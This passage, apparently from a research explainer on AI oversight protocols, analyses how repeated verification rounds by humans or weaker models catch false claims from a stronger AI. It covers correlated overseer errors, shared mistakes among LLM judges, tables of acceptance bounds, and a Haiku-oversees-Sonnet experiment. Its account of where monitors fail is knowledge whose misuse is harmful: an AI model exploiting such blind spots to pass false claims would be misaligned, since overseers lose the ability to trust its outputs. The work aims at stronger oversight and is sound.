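This is about 10% instead of 0.7%, and extra rounds cannot bring it below 10%. Each round removes careful overseers from those still reviewing the false claim, so 93% of those left in the fifth round are people who misread the format.

Zhang and colleagues' proof requires the limits on $e$ and $h$ to hold whatever happened earlier, though the rounds don't have to be independent. The limits don't hold in this example, because an overseer who has passed four checks on a false claim is very likely to pass the fifth. An average error rate measured across many people is therefore not enough.

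Adding different language models may not solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by a model that rates texts against written criteria. Three language models judged the same cases and repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. The official rating may have been debatable in some of these cases. Still, a researcher who simulates three overseers with three models shouldn't count them as three independent opinions.

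### What extra rounds cost

More rounds also give the overseer more chances to reject a true claim. If the AI system always supplies what the overseer needs, a true claim passes $k$ rounds with probability at least $(1-h)^k$. The table uses $e = 0.3$ and Zhang and colleagues' limits.

| Rounds | False claims accepted, $h$ = 0.1 | True claims accepted, $h$ = 0.1 | False claims accepted, $h$ = 0.3 | True claims accepted, $h$ = 0.3 |
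|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 37% | At least 90% | At most 51% | At least 70% |
| 3 | At most 5.1% | At least 73% | At most 13% | At least 34% |
| 5 | At most 0.7% | At least 59% | At most 3.5% | At least 17% |

Suppose an organization wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. With $h$ = 0.1, no number of rounds guarantees both. With $h$ = 0.03, three rounds guarantee accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91% of true ones. Making each check easier can therefore be more useful than adding checks.

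Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication of two large tables of numbers. Redoing the whole calculation correctly would expose any error, but they assume a person would manage this only about 94% of the time, so as many as 6% of false results could pass. Five smaller, randomized checks with the same total effort would let through at most 3.3% of false results and still accept at least 91% of true ones. Splitting the work helps only if each check becomes much easier, because the person has less time for each one.

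These human error rates are assumptions, and Zhang and colleagues tested only models. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 oversaw the stronger Sonnet 4.6. It accepted, without changes, 15% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. Haiku was a useful overseer on the science questions but not on the harder test, so error rates measured on easier questions can't be applied to harder ones.

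Haiku chose its own questions instead of following a fixed set of checks, so its results don't give values for $e$ or $h$. Researchers could measure $h$ safely by having people perform prescribed checks on a mix of claims that the researchers already know to be true or false. Each person would need to do many checks at several levels of difficulty, because a single check can't show whether that person's mistakes repeat.
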